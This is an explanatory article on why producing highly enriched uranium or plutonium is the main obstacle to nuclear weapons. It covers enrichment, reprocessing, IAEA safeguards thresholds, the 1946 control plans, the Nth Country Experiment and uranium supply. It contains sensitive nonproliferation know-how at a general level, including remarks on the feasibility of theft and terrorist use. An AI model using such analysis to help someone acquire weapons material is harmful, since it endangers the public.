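# Fissile material production as the main barrier to nuclear weapons

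## What a nuclear weapon needs and where fissile material comes from

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Very few materials can sustain fission fast enough to explode, and the weapons that states have built rely on two of them, highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Neither can be mined, because uranium ore contains only a low concentration of the right kind of uranium atom, and plutonium occurs in the ground only in traces. A state that wants a weapon therefore needs an industry to produce one of them, unless it gets the material from someone else.

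A long-standing view in the study of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more states) is that producing fissile material is the main obstacle, and that knowing how a bomb works is a much smaller one. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *Going Nuclear* (2001) says that most states could draw up an early-generation design, and that the major technical barrier is obtaining the material. In a study for Congress, *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), the US Office of Technology Assessment divides the work into making the material, turning it into a weapon and fitting the weapon to a delivery system, and ranks the first as the hardest. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp open their 2008 *Physics Today* article with the same judgement.

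The other steps in building a weapon are also hard, though less so than obtaining fissile material. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a reliable weapon requires a technical team with special facilities and money, and Iraq spent several years on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb without having succeeded by the 1991 Gulf War. Still, outside analysts rely on fissile material to estimate warhead numbers. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, bases its estimates partly on how much HEU and plutonium each state has probably produced.

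### Isotopes, the chain reaction and critical mass

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one percent.

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split, releasing energy and usually two or three neutrons. If, on average, exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate. If more than one does, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it grows exponentially until the material blows itself apart.

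Many neutrons escape through the surface without splitting a nucleus. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so it loses too many. The critical mass is the amount at which neutron production just balances the losses and the chain reaction sustains itself. It depends on the isotope, purity, density and shape of the material, and on whatever surrounds it. Based on figures in the National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is nearly five times that of plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium. Dilution has an even larger effect. The critical mass of uranium at 20 percent uranium-235 is about fourteen times that of uranium at 90 percent, by the estimates in a 2012 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

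Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium-238 splits only when a neutron hits it with enough energy, and too few of the neutrons released still have enough to split more of it. It absorbs many of the others, so no quantity of natural uranium will explode. A reactor can still run on natural uranium because graphite or heavy water in the core slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. A bomb depends on fast neutrons because there is no time to slow them down.

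Physicists use "fissile" for isotopes that neutrons of any energy can split, but policy writers use "fissile material" for anything that can sustain the fast chain reaction of an explosion, which in practice means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. HEU contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and "weapons-grade" usually means about 90 percent. Uranium below 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors use LEU of 3 to 5 percent.

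### Two routes from the mine

Both routes start with the same rock and separate after the mill.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and milling (both routes) | Ore, commonly 0.03 to 0.2 percent uranium | Yellowcake, a uranium oxide concentrate still at 0.7 percent uranium-235 |
| Conversion (uranium route) | Yellowcake | Uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns easily into gas |
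| Enrichment (uranium route) | Gas at 0.7 percent uranium-235 | A small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one |
| Conversion back to a solid (uranium route) | Enriched gas | HEU metal |
| Irradiation in a reactor (plutonium route) | Natural or low-enriched uranium fuel | Used fuel: mostly uranium, with some plutonium and highly radioactive fission products |
| Reprocessing (plutonium route) | Used fuel | Separated plutonium, leftover uranium and waste |

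Enrichment is laborious because the two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Nearly all methods rely on the small difference in mass, so each pass through a machine changes the mixture only slightly, and a plant must repeat the process many times. Engineers measure the total effort in separative work units.

The plutonium route uses uranium-238, the isotope that the uranium route discards. Inside a reactor, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron and then decay into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more it accumulates other, less convenient plutonium isotopes. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them, and a state using this route needs no enrichment.

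Used fuel is highly radioactive, however, so operators have to separate the plutonium from it behind heavy shielding. According to the National Academies, a used fuel assembly from a modern power reactor still gives a dose of about 2,500 rem an hour at one metre, ten years after leaving the core. Someone standing there would receive 500 rem in about twelve minutes, a dose that kills about half the people exposed to it.

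The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. The panel lists India and Pakistan as still producing fissile material for military use, believes that Israel produces plutonium, and says North Korea can make both materials.

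### The overlap with civilian nuclear power

Almost every row of that table also describes a step in making or recycling fuel for nuclear power plants. The overlap is clearest in enrichment. Commercial plants enrich uranium to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and the National Academies estimate that this takes half or more of the total effort needed to reach 90 percent, because there is the most unwanted uranium-238 to remove in the early stages. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate in Physics Today that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could instead make HEU for dozens of weapons a year.

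Much the same is true of plutonium. According to the IPFM, Britain and France have declared about 216 tonnes of their separated plutonium civilian, more than the roughly 140 tonnes that all nuclear-armed states together hold in weapons or keep available for weapons use.

Power stations are not the usual source of fissile material for bombs. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that diverting material from commercial plants was neither the easiest nor the most efficient route, and in 1993 it knew of no military programme that had relied on the grade of plutonium that power reactors normally produce. The civilian industry mainly supplies a weapons programme with trained people, equipment and a lawful reason to own nuclear plants.

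### The treaty and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is meant to manage this overlap. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). All other members forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Its safeguards include accounting for nuclear material, seals, cameras and visits. In 2024 it performed more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 locations. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and items there, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

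Safeguards work by alerting governments early enough to act, but they cannot physically stop anyone. Their reach depends on which agreements a state has signed. The basic agreement centres on material declared by the state, and a supplement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA considers that it can credibly rule out undeclared material and activities only where both are in force, according to the Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

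A member can also build up weapons-usable material under inspection, withdraw from the treaty and then assert that safeguards no longer apply to the stock. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out this weakness in 1993. Withdrawal remains a real possibility. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a debate over withdrawal in Iran's parliament that November.

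### How much material counts

IAEA inspectors judge the seriousness of a loss against the "significant quantity", which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU. For uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. At the ore grades in the table above, producing 10 tonnes of natural uranium requires between 5,000 and 33,000 tonnes of rock. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, or about 5,500 significant quantities.

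Significant quantities are planning figures. The glossary states that they allow for losses in processing and are not critical masses, but people often misread them. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, describes them as the minimum amounts for a critical mass. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for inspection. The agency still uses them. For HEU, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month.

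Critics have argued for decades that the values are too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called them outdated and technically wrong, and in 1994 asked for an eightfold cut, which would lower the plutonium value to 1 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, according to George Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). Moore explains that the IAEA's figure has not changed because halving it would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among the member states.

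The figure can also be too low for uranium that only just counts as HEU. One hundred kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment contains 20 kg of uranium-235, or four-fifths of a significant quantity. But uranium this dilute has a very large critical mass, and under an older IAEA rule of thumb, which multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, the same stock amounts to only 4 "effective kilograms". Arms Control Wonk used this example to argue that such a stock falls well short of a bomb's worth unless its owner enriches it further.

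The dispute over the threshold matters less than it first appears in explaining what stops a state from building a weapon. A smaller threshold means that a working plant produces enough material for a first weapon sooner, but the state must still build the plant. For someone trying to steal the material, however, a factor of eight could decide whether a theft is worth attempting.

### What "barrier" means, and for whom

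Writers who call material production the main barrier may mean that it is technically difficult, expensive, slow or likely to be detected. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on new reactor designs, has a method for judging how well a nuclear system resists misuse. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) scores these four factors separately, along with the type of material and the efficiency of inspection.

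Technical difficulty is the skill and equipment the work requires. Cost covers money and staff. Time runs from the decision to the finished material, and visibility is the chance that outsiders notice before then. These barriers often occur together. A gaseous diffusion plant, the older type of enrichment plant, is hard to build, expensive, slow to finish and conspicuous. But a new technology can lower one barrier without lowering another. Gas centrifuges are technically demanding, but a centrifuge plant is smaller and uses far less electricity, so outsiders are less likely to notice it.

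Published estimates of the time needed to make a weapon cover different stages of the work. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn HEU or plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months if it started with LEU or natural uranium. Both estimates assume that every necessary plant already exists and that the rest of the weapon is ready. They exclude the years needed to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which make up most of the delay for a state that starts with nothing.

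The four barriers apply differently to a group that is not a state. A government can mine uranium, finance a plant for a decade and order its scientists to staff it. A terrorist organisation can do none of this on the necessary scale and would have to steal or buy finished material. The Generation IV International Forum therefore treats the two threats separately, using "proliferation resistance" for the state that owns the plants and "physical protection" for thieves and saboteurs. A group that obtained HEU or plutonium would bypass the stage that the Office of Technology Assessment ranks as hardest, along with most of the international controls, which concentrate on production. Preventing this depends on guards, locks and accurate accounts of the material rather than on the difficulty of enrichment. These measures have failed before. The NRDC pressed its case in the 1990s after police had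 seized kilogram quantities of stolen Russian nuclear material on the black market.

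## Controlling materials instead of knowledge

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them. The reasoning dates from the first months after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to the new United Nations about atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and three executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell.

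*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make fissile material in quantity. Historians usually call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### Why the consultants chose materials

The consultants did not expect secrecy to protect the United States for long. Competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics, and a bomb required much the same industries that countries build to raise their standard of living. The consultants wrote that most informed people accepted that the American monopoly would change greatly within five to twenty years.

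*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* still put some value on secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States would have to disclose in early negotiations might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year programme. In the chapter on the transition to international control, the consultants thought American theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or nothing significant, and that producing weapons would take many years in either case. They distinguished theory from know-how, the skill people acquire only by doing the work, and did not expect early disclosures to pass that on.

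Material looked easier to control than knowledge because all of it starts with uranium, the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. A reactor can turn thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, into an explosive material, but only if it has uranium to start with. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that absolute control of uranium would be enough to control raw materials, and added thorium in case some uranium escaped control. It admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if a country could get atomic energy from clay or iron. It also relied on the belief of geologists at the time that rich deposits formed only under very special conditions, which would limit the area to be watched.

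Barnard and colleagues began with the obvious proposal, to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban, but rejected it because peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to establish what its owner intended to do with the product. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check employees as well as meters and accounts. They also expected that few able scientists would want a career in policing, and that those who chose it would fall behind the technology until they could no longer recognise a new kind of plant. But they saw national rivalry as the main difficulty. A country whose neighbour owned a plutonium-producing reactor would fear that the neighbour might switch it to weapons, and this fear would itself be a reason to start a secret programme.

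The consultants proposed making the activity itself unlawful for states. For example, only an international Atomic Development Authority could mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended, and nobody would have to wait for proof of misuse. The Authority would also do research, including research on explosives, so that its staff would know what to look for. It would spread its plants among many countries. The consultants accepted that it could not defend a plant against the host country's army. But a seizure would be a plain sign of warlike intent, and other countries would have similar plants on their own soil, so they would have time to react.

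### Safe and dangerous activities

An authority that ran everything nuclear would have been hard to tolerate, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leaving part of the field to states and companies. It called an activity dangerous if the installation, as built or subtly altered, would solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity, and turning it into weapons. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, the plants that extract the plutonium and research on atomic explosives all counted as dangerous.

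Activities were considered safe if, under light supervision, they could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever their operators intended. The use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science was the clearest case. Small research reactors also qualified, and some power reactors did so more marginally.

The safe reactors would burn fuel that only the dangerous plants could make. The consultants reckoned that every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor would require about one in a dangerous reactor, so roughly half of any large nuclear power industry would belong to the Authority. They also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to move as technology changed. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought enrichment would probably always require such plants, but warned that this was "not a law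 of nature". The gas centrifuge later made it possible to enrich uranium in smaller plants that used much less power.

The licensed reactors also depended on "denaturing", which means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. The consultants believed the mixture would be useless for a bomb by any method then known but would work just as well in a reactor. Time magazine called this the "heart & soul" of the report, but the consultants had been more cautious, writing that a country could remove the denaturant, though only with a large effort and complex plants, and that material diverted from one power reactor might yield a small number of weapons after two or three years.

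Public misunderstanding led General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, to convene twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas from the group of consultants. The State Department released their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the report. The scientists denied that a system based solely on denaturing could be adequately safe. They estimated that building plants to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such plants would need only months, so it would be unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that none existed. They also said that denaturing some materials would make a weapon far less effective but still possible.

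Denaturing is therefore only as effective as the search for secret separation plants. The 20 percent enrichment threshold between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU) still reflects the idea. For plutonium, it led to a long dispute over how much the extra isotopes in power-reactor fuel hinder weapons use.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch put *The Baruch Plan* (1946) before the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The plan kept the international authority and made control of uranium one of the authority's earliest tasks, but allowed managerial control as an alternative to ownership. Baruch also told the delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

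The main change was the emphasis on punishment. Baruch estimated that once the authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one could have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, so he wanted no country to be able to veto penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system, including the penalties, was working.

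A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting instead by banning the manufacture and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as the American diplomat Smith (1946) reported by telegram. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Peter Kihss's newspaper story of the day, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and said the plan violated the UN Charter. The matter then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the plan got no further.

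Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure of the Baruch Plan overdetermined. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, their trust in each other had been declining since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The proposed order of events gave them little reason to change their minds, because the United States would still have had bomb-making facilities on its territory throughout the transition. The consultants had made this point to reassure American readers.

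These causes were political and do not undermine the technical premise. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report* (1946) endorsed the finding that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. Governments eventually settled on a system in which states own the dangerous plants and the IAEA inspects them. The consultants had unanimously rejected a very similar system. The IAEA also operates on a much smaller scale than they thought necessary, averaging only two or three field checks per location in 2024.

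### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1946, how much a newcomer could learn about bomb design without access to secrets was still a matter of opinion. France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts called the question of how many more countries would follow the "Nth country problem". In the 1960s, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tried to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

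The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They could use published literature and unclassified computing and technical help. Their weapon had to have a "militarily significant" yield, and a few such weapons had to be enough to give a small nation more influence in its foreign relations. The three communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

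The managers had planned for one year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and held a hypothetical test in April 1967. They then spent months briefing officials around the country in the style of a television news programme.

It is harder to establish how good the design was, because government reviewers have blacked out nearly all the technical content. A State Department notice from the time called the design workable. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, had told him it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

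In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, saw no evidence that the newcomers' bomb design was a success and suspected that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Two Livermore reviewers had written that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the newcomers' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted.

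A document released since then weakens that criticism somewhat. When Frank introduced one of the classified briefings, he said that only two facts about the experiment were not secret, and one of them was that it had succeeded. The laboratory therefore did regard it as a success. But nobody built the device, so the success was that experienced designers found a paper design believable.

Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done as well, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of new literature to read. And they did not have to produce the material. In the laboratory's cost appendix, plutonium was the major expense of the imaginary country's programme, at about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants and $10 million a year to run them. The plants would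 have employed several hundred people.

### Tacit knowledge and bad management

A paper design is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so it spreads mainly through practice and personal contact. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this distinction from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* is the classic argument that building a bomb takes much more than material and a design.

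MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected the difficulty to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

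If so much of the skill depends on people's experience, it can be lost when they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore wrote of the possible "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the gradual loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) applied the idea to intelligence assessment. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge, which he calls a "show slower", is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but that it makes early failures more common, raises the cost and delays the result. American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty designers at that level. An analyst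 who counts only a country's equipment and documents is therefore likely to expect a bomb too soon.

Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, puts more weight on management. At least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have failed outright, and the successful ones have generally taken far longer than expected, even though equipment and knowledge were spreading. In a review of the book, Hibbs (2013) says the puzzle is why so many later states needed much more time than the United States, which built nuclear weapons first.

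Hymans's explanation is that rulers in developing countries undermine the professionalism of the scientists and engineers they depend on, and so thwart their own ambitions. The book's case studies are Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina. Hymans argues against "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb has become so easy that more and more states are bound to do it.

### Which stage needs the skill

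These objections count against the importance of material only if the missing skill is in weaponisation. If producing material takes at least as much skill, they help explain why production is so hard. The cases Dennis describes include both kinds of difficulty.

| Programme | What it had | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1940s | Documents on the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs | It needed four years to build a nuclear industry, and had to reinvent American methods |
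| Britain, after 1946 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs | It had to rebuild much of the American effort for itself after Congress cut off cooperation |
| Livermore, 1950s | All the written knowledge of Los Alamos | Its first two test devices failed |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Reportedly, Chinese blueprints and enough HEU for two bombs | The gift seems to have made little difference to its speed |
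| Iraq, before 1991 | Calutrons, a wartime American type of enrichment machine | It might have built a bomb in time, but could not have made many |
| Libya, until 2003 | The promise of a complete production system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan | It never assembled the system, and it is unclear who in Libya could have used it |

Livermore and Pakistan provide the best evidence that weaponisation is difficult in its own right, since neither lacked material for a first device. Livermore's failures are weaker evidence because its designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques, which a new nuclear state doesn't need to do. Pakistan is a harder case to explain, because if material were the only obstacle, HEU for two bombs and a set of blueprints should have been enough for it to build a weapon without further delay. However, Dennis relies on press accounts here, and a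 government that wants a lasting arsenal has reason to keep building its own plants even after receiving help from a friendly state. Iraq's years of unfinished work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb are also evidence that weaponisation is difficult.

The Soviet and Iraqi experience with production supports the opposite conclusion. Soviet scientists had a description of a working bomb but still needed four years to build the industry to make one. Iraq's problem with calutrons was in enrichment. Dennis also describes how physicists in the 1930s struggled to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and others at Berkeley had published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not make one work without hiring somebody trained at Berkeley. Enrichment and reprocessing plants likewise consist of unfamiliar equipment that has to run reliably,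 and they need many more skilled people than a design team does (several hundred plant workers compared with three physicists in the Livermore exercise).

Tacit knowledge therefore probably strengthens the case for material as the main barrier. A shortage of experienced engineers should hurt a country most in producing material, which requires the most of them. Bad management should also do more harm to a large industrial project that lasts for years than to a small group of designers. The US Army seems to have understood this when it put Groves, who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money on production plants. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of cases, and Hymans's failure rate covers whole projects and doesn't show the stage at which each one failed.

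The need for skill can also fall over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" but is now done by a machine that laboratories can buy. Ready-made enrichment equipment also has some of its maker's experience built in, and an AI system that could coach inexperienced staff might supply more. Libya's case suggests, however, that buying equipment is of limited use to a country with nobody trained to run it.

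### What "dominant barrier" can mean

For a state starting from nothing, it makes most sense to call fissile material production the main barrier because it takes up most of the time, money and staff that go into a first weapon and creates most of the risk of discovery. One test is to estimate how much sooner the state would finish if one obstacle were removed. Acheson's committee thought that the information it had in mind would save at most about one year in five, and the Soviet Union needed four years despite having stolen the plans. Ready-made material would probably save much more time, though Pakistan's experience suggests that a bomb might not follow at once.

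Weaponisation can look easier than it is because a government can work on it while building the production plants. If the bomb's other parts are ready before the material is, the difficulty of making them adds nothing to the total time. A state that already has a large enrichment industry or gets material from abroad has passed the longest stage, so weaponisation may account for most of its remaining delay.

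A terrorist group cannot produce fissile material, so the barrier is getting hold of some. After that, the outcome depends on skill. Wellerstein notes that the Livermore designers were aiming for a yield of about a dozen kilotons, which would matter to a state, but that less than one kiloton could be enough for terrorists. Ted Taylor, a former weapons designer, made that argument when he warned about nuclear theft in the 1970s. Few groups meet the two conditions Selden gave after the attacks of September 2001, when he said that a terrorist group could certainly build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

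The claim that fissile material production is the main barrier to nuclear weapons is too strong if it means that anyone with the material can make a bomb. The Nth Country Experiment supports only the narrower claim that very good physicists could work out a believable design from open sources. Material and knowledge are not really alternatives either, because a production plant is useless without people who know how to run it.

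The policy of controlling materials can still be sound after both corrections. Inspectors can weigh uranium and visit a plant, but they have no comparable way to track what engineers know. The policy also does not require governments to publish what they know about weapons. The National Security Archive campaigns for declassification and has appealed against some of the deletions from the Livermore papers. It regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation, but still accepts that design information deserves special protection.

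## Obtaining and converting natural uranium

Both routes to a bomb start with uranium, so whoever controlled the world's supply could in principle stop a weapons programme before it had an enrichment plant or a reactor. The American and British governments tried to gain this control for their own benefit almost two years before the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants recommended giving it to an international authority.

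### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with General Groves as chairman, to find and buy uranium and thorium abroad. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves wanted to supply the Manhattan Project and keep ore away from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. He started a secret survey of uranium supplies, the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages. The richest known ore came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and Belgium gave the two governments first claim on it.

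By the end of 1945 the effort looked like a success. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told the US Secretary of War that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium from countries already producing it. The group held 60 percent of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could develop soon, but only 35 percent of those worth mining if cost were ignored. Groves wrote that complete control was impossible, but thought that only Russia and possibly Sweden could challenge the group in the near future. He added that Russia's ore was so inferior that it would probably be unavailable unless costs were "completely disregarded".

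The Soviet government did disregard them. It mined low-grade ore in Central Asia, took over mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and tested a bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves's letter. The shortage still mattered at first. Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the physicist Yuli Khariton later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, thought this had saved about a year. So the Trust may have delayed the Soviet project, but it had little chance of keeping a determined government short of uranium for long. Groves himself estimated that an atomic project needed a minimum working stock of only 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

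Prospectors then showed that uranium was much more common than anyone had assumed. In March 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission more than doubled the price it paid for high-grade ore and offered $10,000 to anyone who developed a productive new mine, as Invention & Technology's *The Uranium Rush* describes. In 1956 alone, Americans found deposits containing about 104,000 tons of uranium oxide, roughly a thousand times Groves's minimum. World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production* puts the world's identified resources at 7.8 million tonnes, with 27 percent in Australia and 16 percent in Kazakhstan. Sweden and Argentina, which were prominent in Groves's letter, are not among the twelve countries it lists.

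### How little a weapon needs

The IAEA's threshold for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, somewhat more than is usually needed to make one significant quantity of HEU. Mines produced 60,213 tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times that threshold, according to the World Nuclear Association. The association represents the nuclear industry, but its figure for 2023 is within one percent of the United Nations figure for that year, 54,059 tonnes, which is the latest official one.

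A power programme needs far more uranium than a weapons programme. World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to lower uranium production in 2026* puts the requirement at about 400 tonnes a year for each power plant that Kazakhstan plans to build.

| Uranium | Tonnes a year | Significant quantities a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World mine output, 2024 | 60,213 | about 6,000 |
| India's mines, 2023 | 485 | 48 |
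| Needs of one planned Kazakh power plant | about 400 | 40 |
| Pakistan's mines, 2023 | 50 | 5 |
| Iran's mines, 2023 | 21 | 2 |

A power station needs more uranium than a weapons programme because it uses up its fuel. A large reactor splits about a tonne of heavy atoms a year, which is only a small fraction of the uranium used to make its fuel, so its owner has to keep buying uranium for decades. A weapon contains kilograms of fissile material, which a state can store once it has been made.

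A country with a large nuclear industry tends to depend on imported uranium, but a weapons programme need not. In 2020 the United States, which has the world's largest reactor fleet, mined 6 tonnes of uranium, while Iran mined 71. American power companies could buy the rest abroad. Iran's output that year could not have supplied even one large power plant, but it was enough for seven significant quantities.

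### Where full inspection begins

IAEA inspectors do not apply full safeguards at uranium mines. Under paragraph 34(c) of the standard safeguards agreement, full accounting starts when uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a state imports such material. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the agency long took such material to mean the product of a conversion plant, so full accounting did not cover yellowcake, which is produced earlier.

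Before that point, states must still report exports and imports of yellowcake for nuclear use to the IAEA. The basic agreement exempts trade for other purposes, but the Additional Protocol requires states to report that too, and to declare their uranium and thorium holdings each year. These reports do not involve the detailed accounts that inspectors check at later stages.

The IAEA has moved the starting point of safeguards earlier by reinterpreting the paragraph, without asking states to amend the agreement. Policy Paper 18, an internal document of 2003, extended safeguards to purified uranyl nitrate, a solution made partway through conversion. In Canada, safeguards then began at the Blind River refinery when workers added drums of yellowcake to the production line, but did not cover the tens of thousands of drums stored there. *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry*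 (Mei, Lockwood and LaMontagne, 2015) dates Policy Paper 21 to December 2013. This policy extended full accounting and regular access to some yellowcake and uranium solutions that are already pure enough.

Improvements in milling were one reason for the change. Some suppliers now advertise concentrate pure enough to make fuel without further processing, and *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate*, a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, examines whether safeguards should therefore extend to mines and mills. Another reason, according to the Stimson Center, was that several proliferators had exploited the weak controls on ore and yellowcake. The center expected some member states to contest the new policy, which creates work for exporters and for an agency already short of inspectors.

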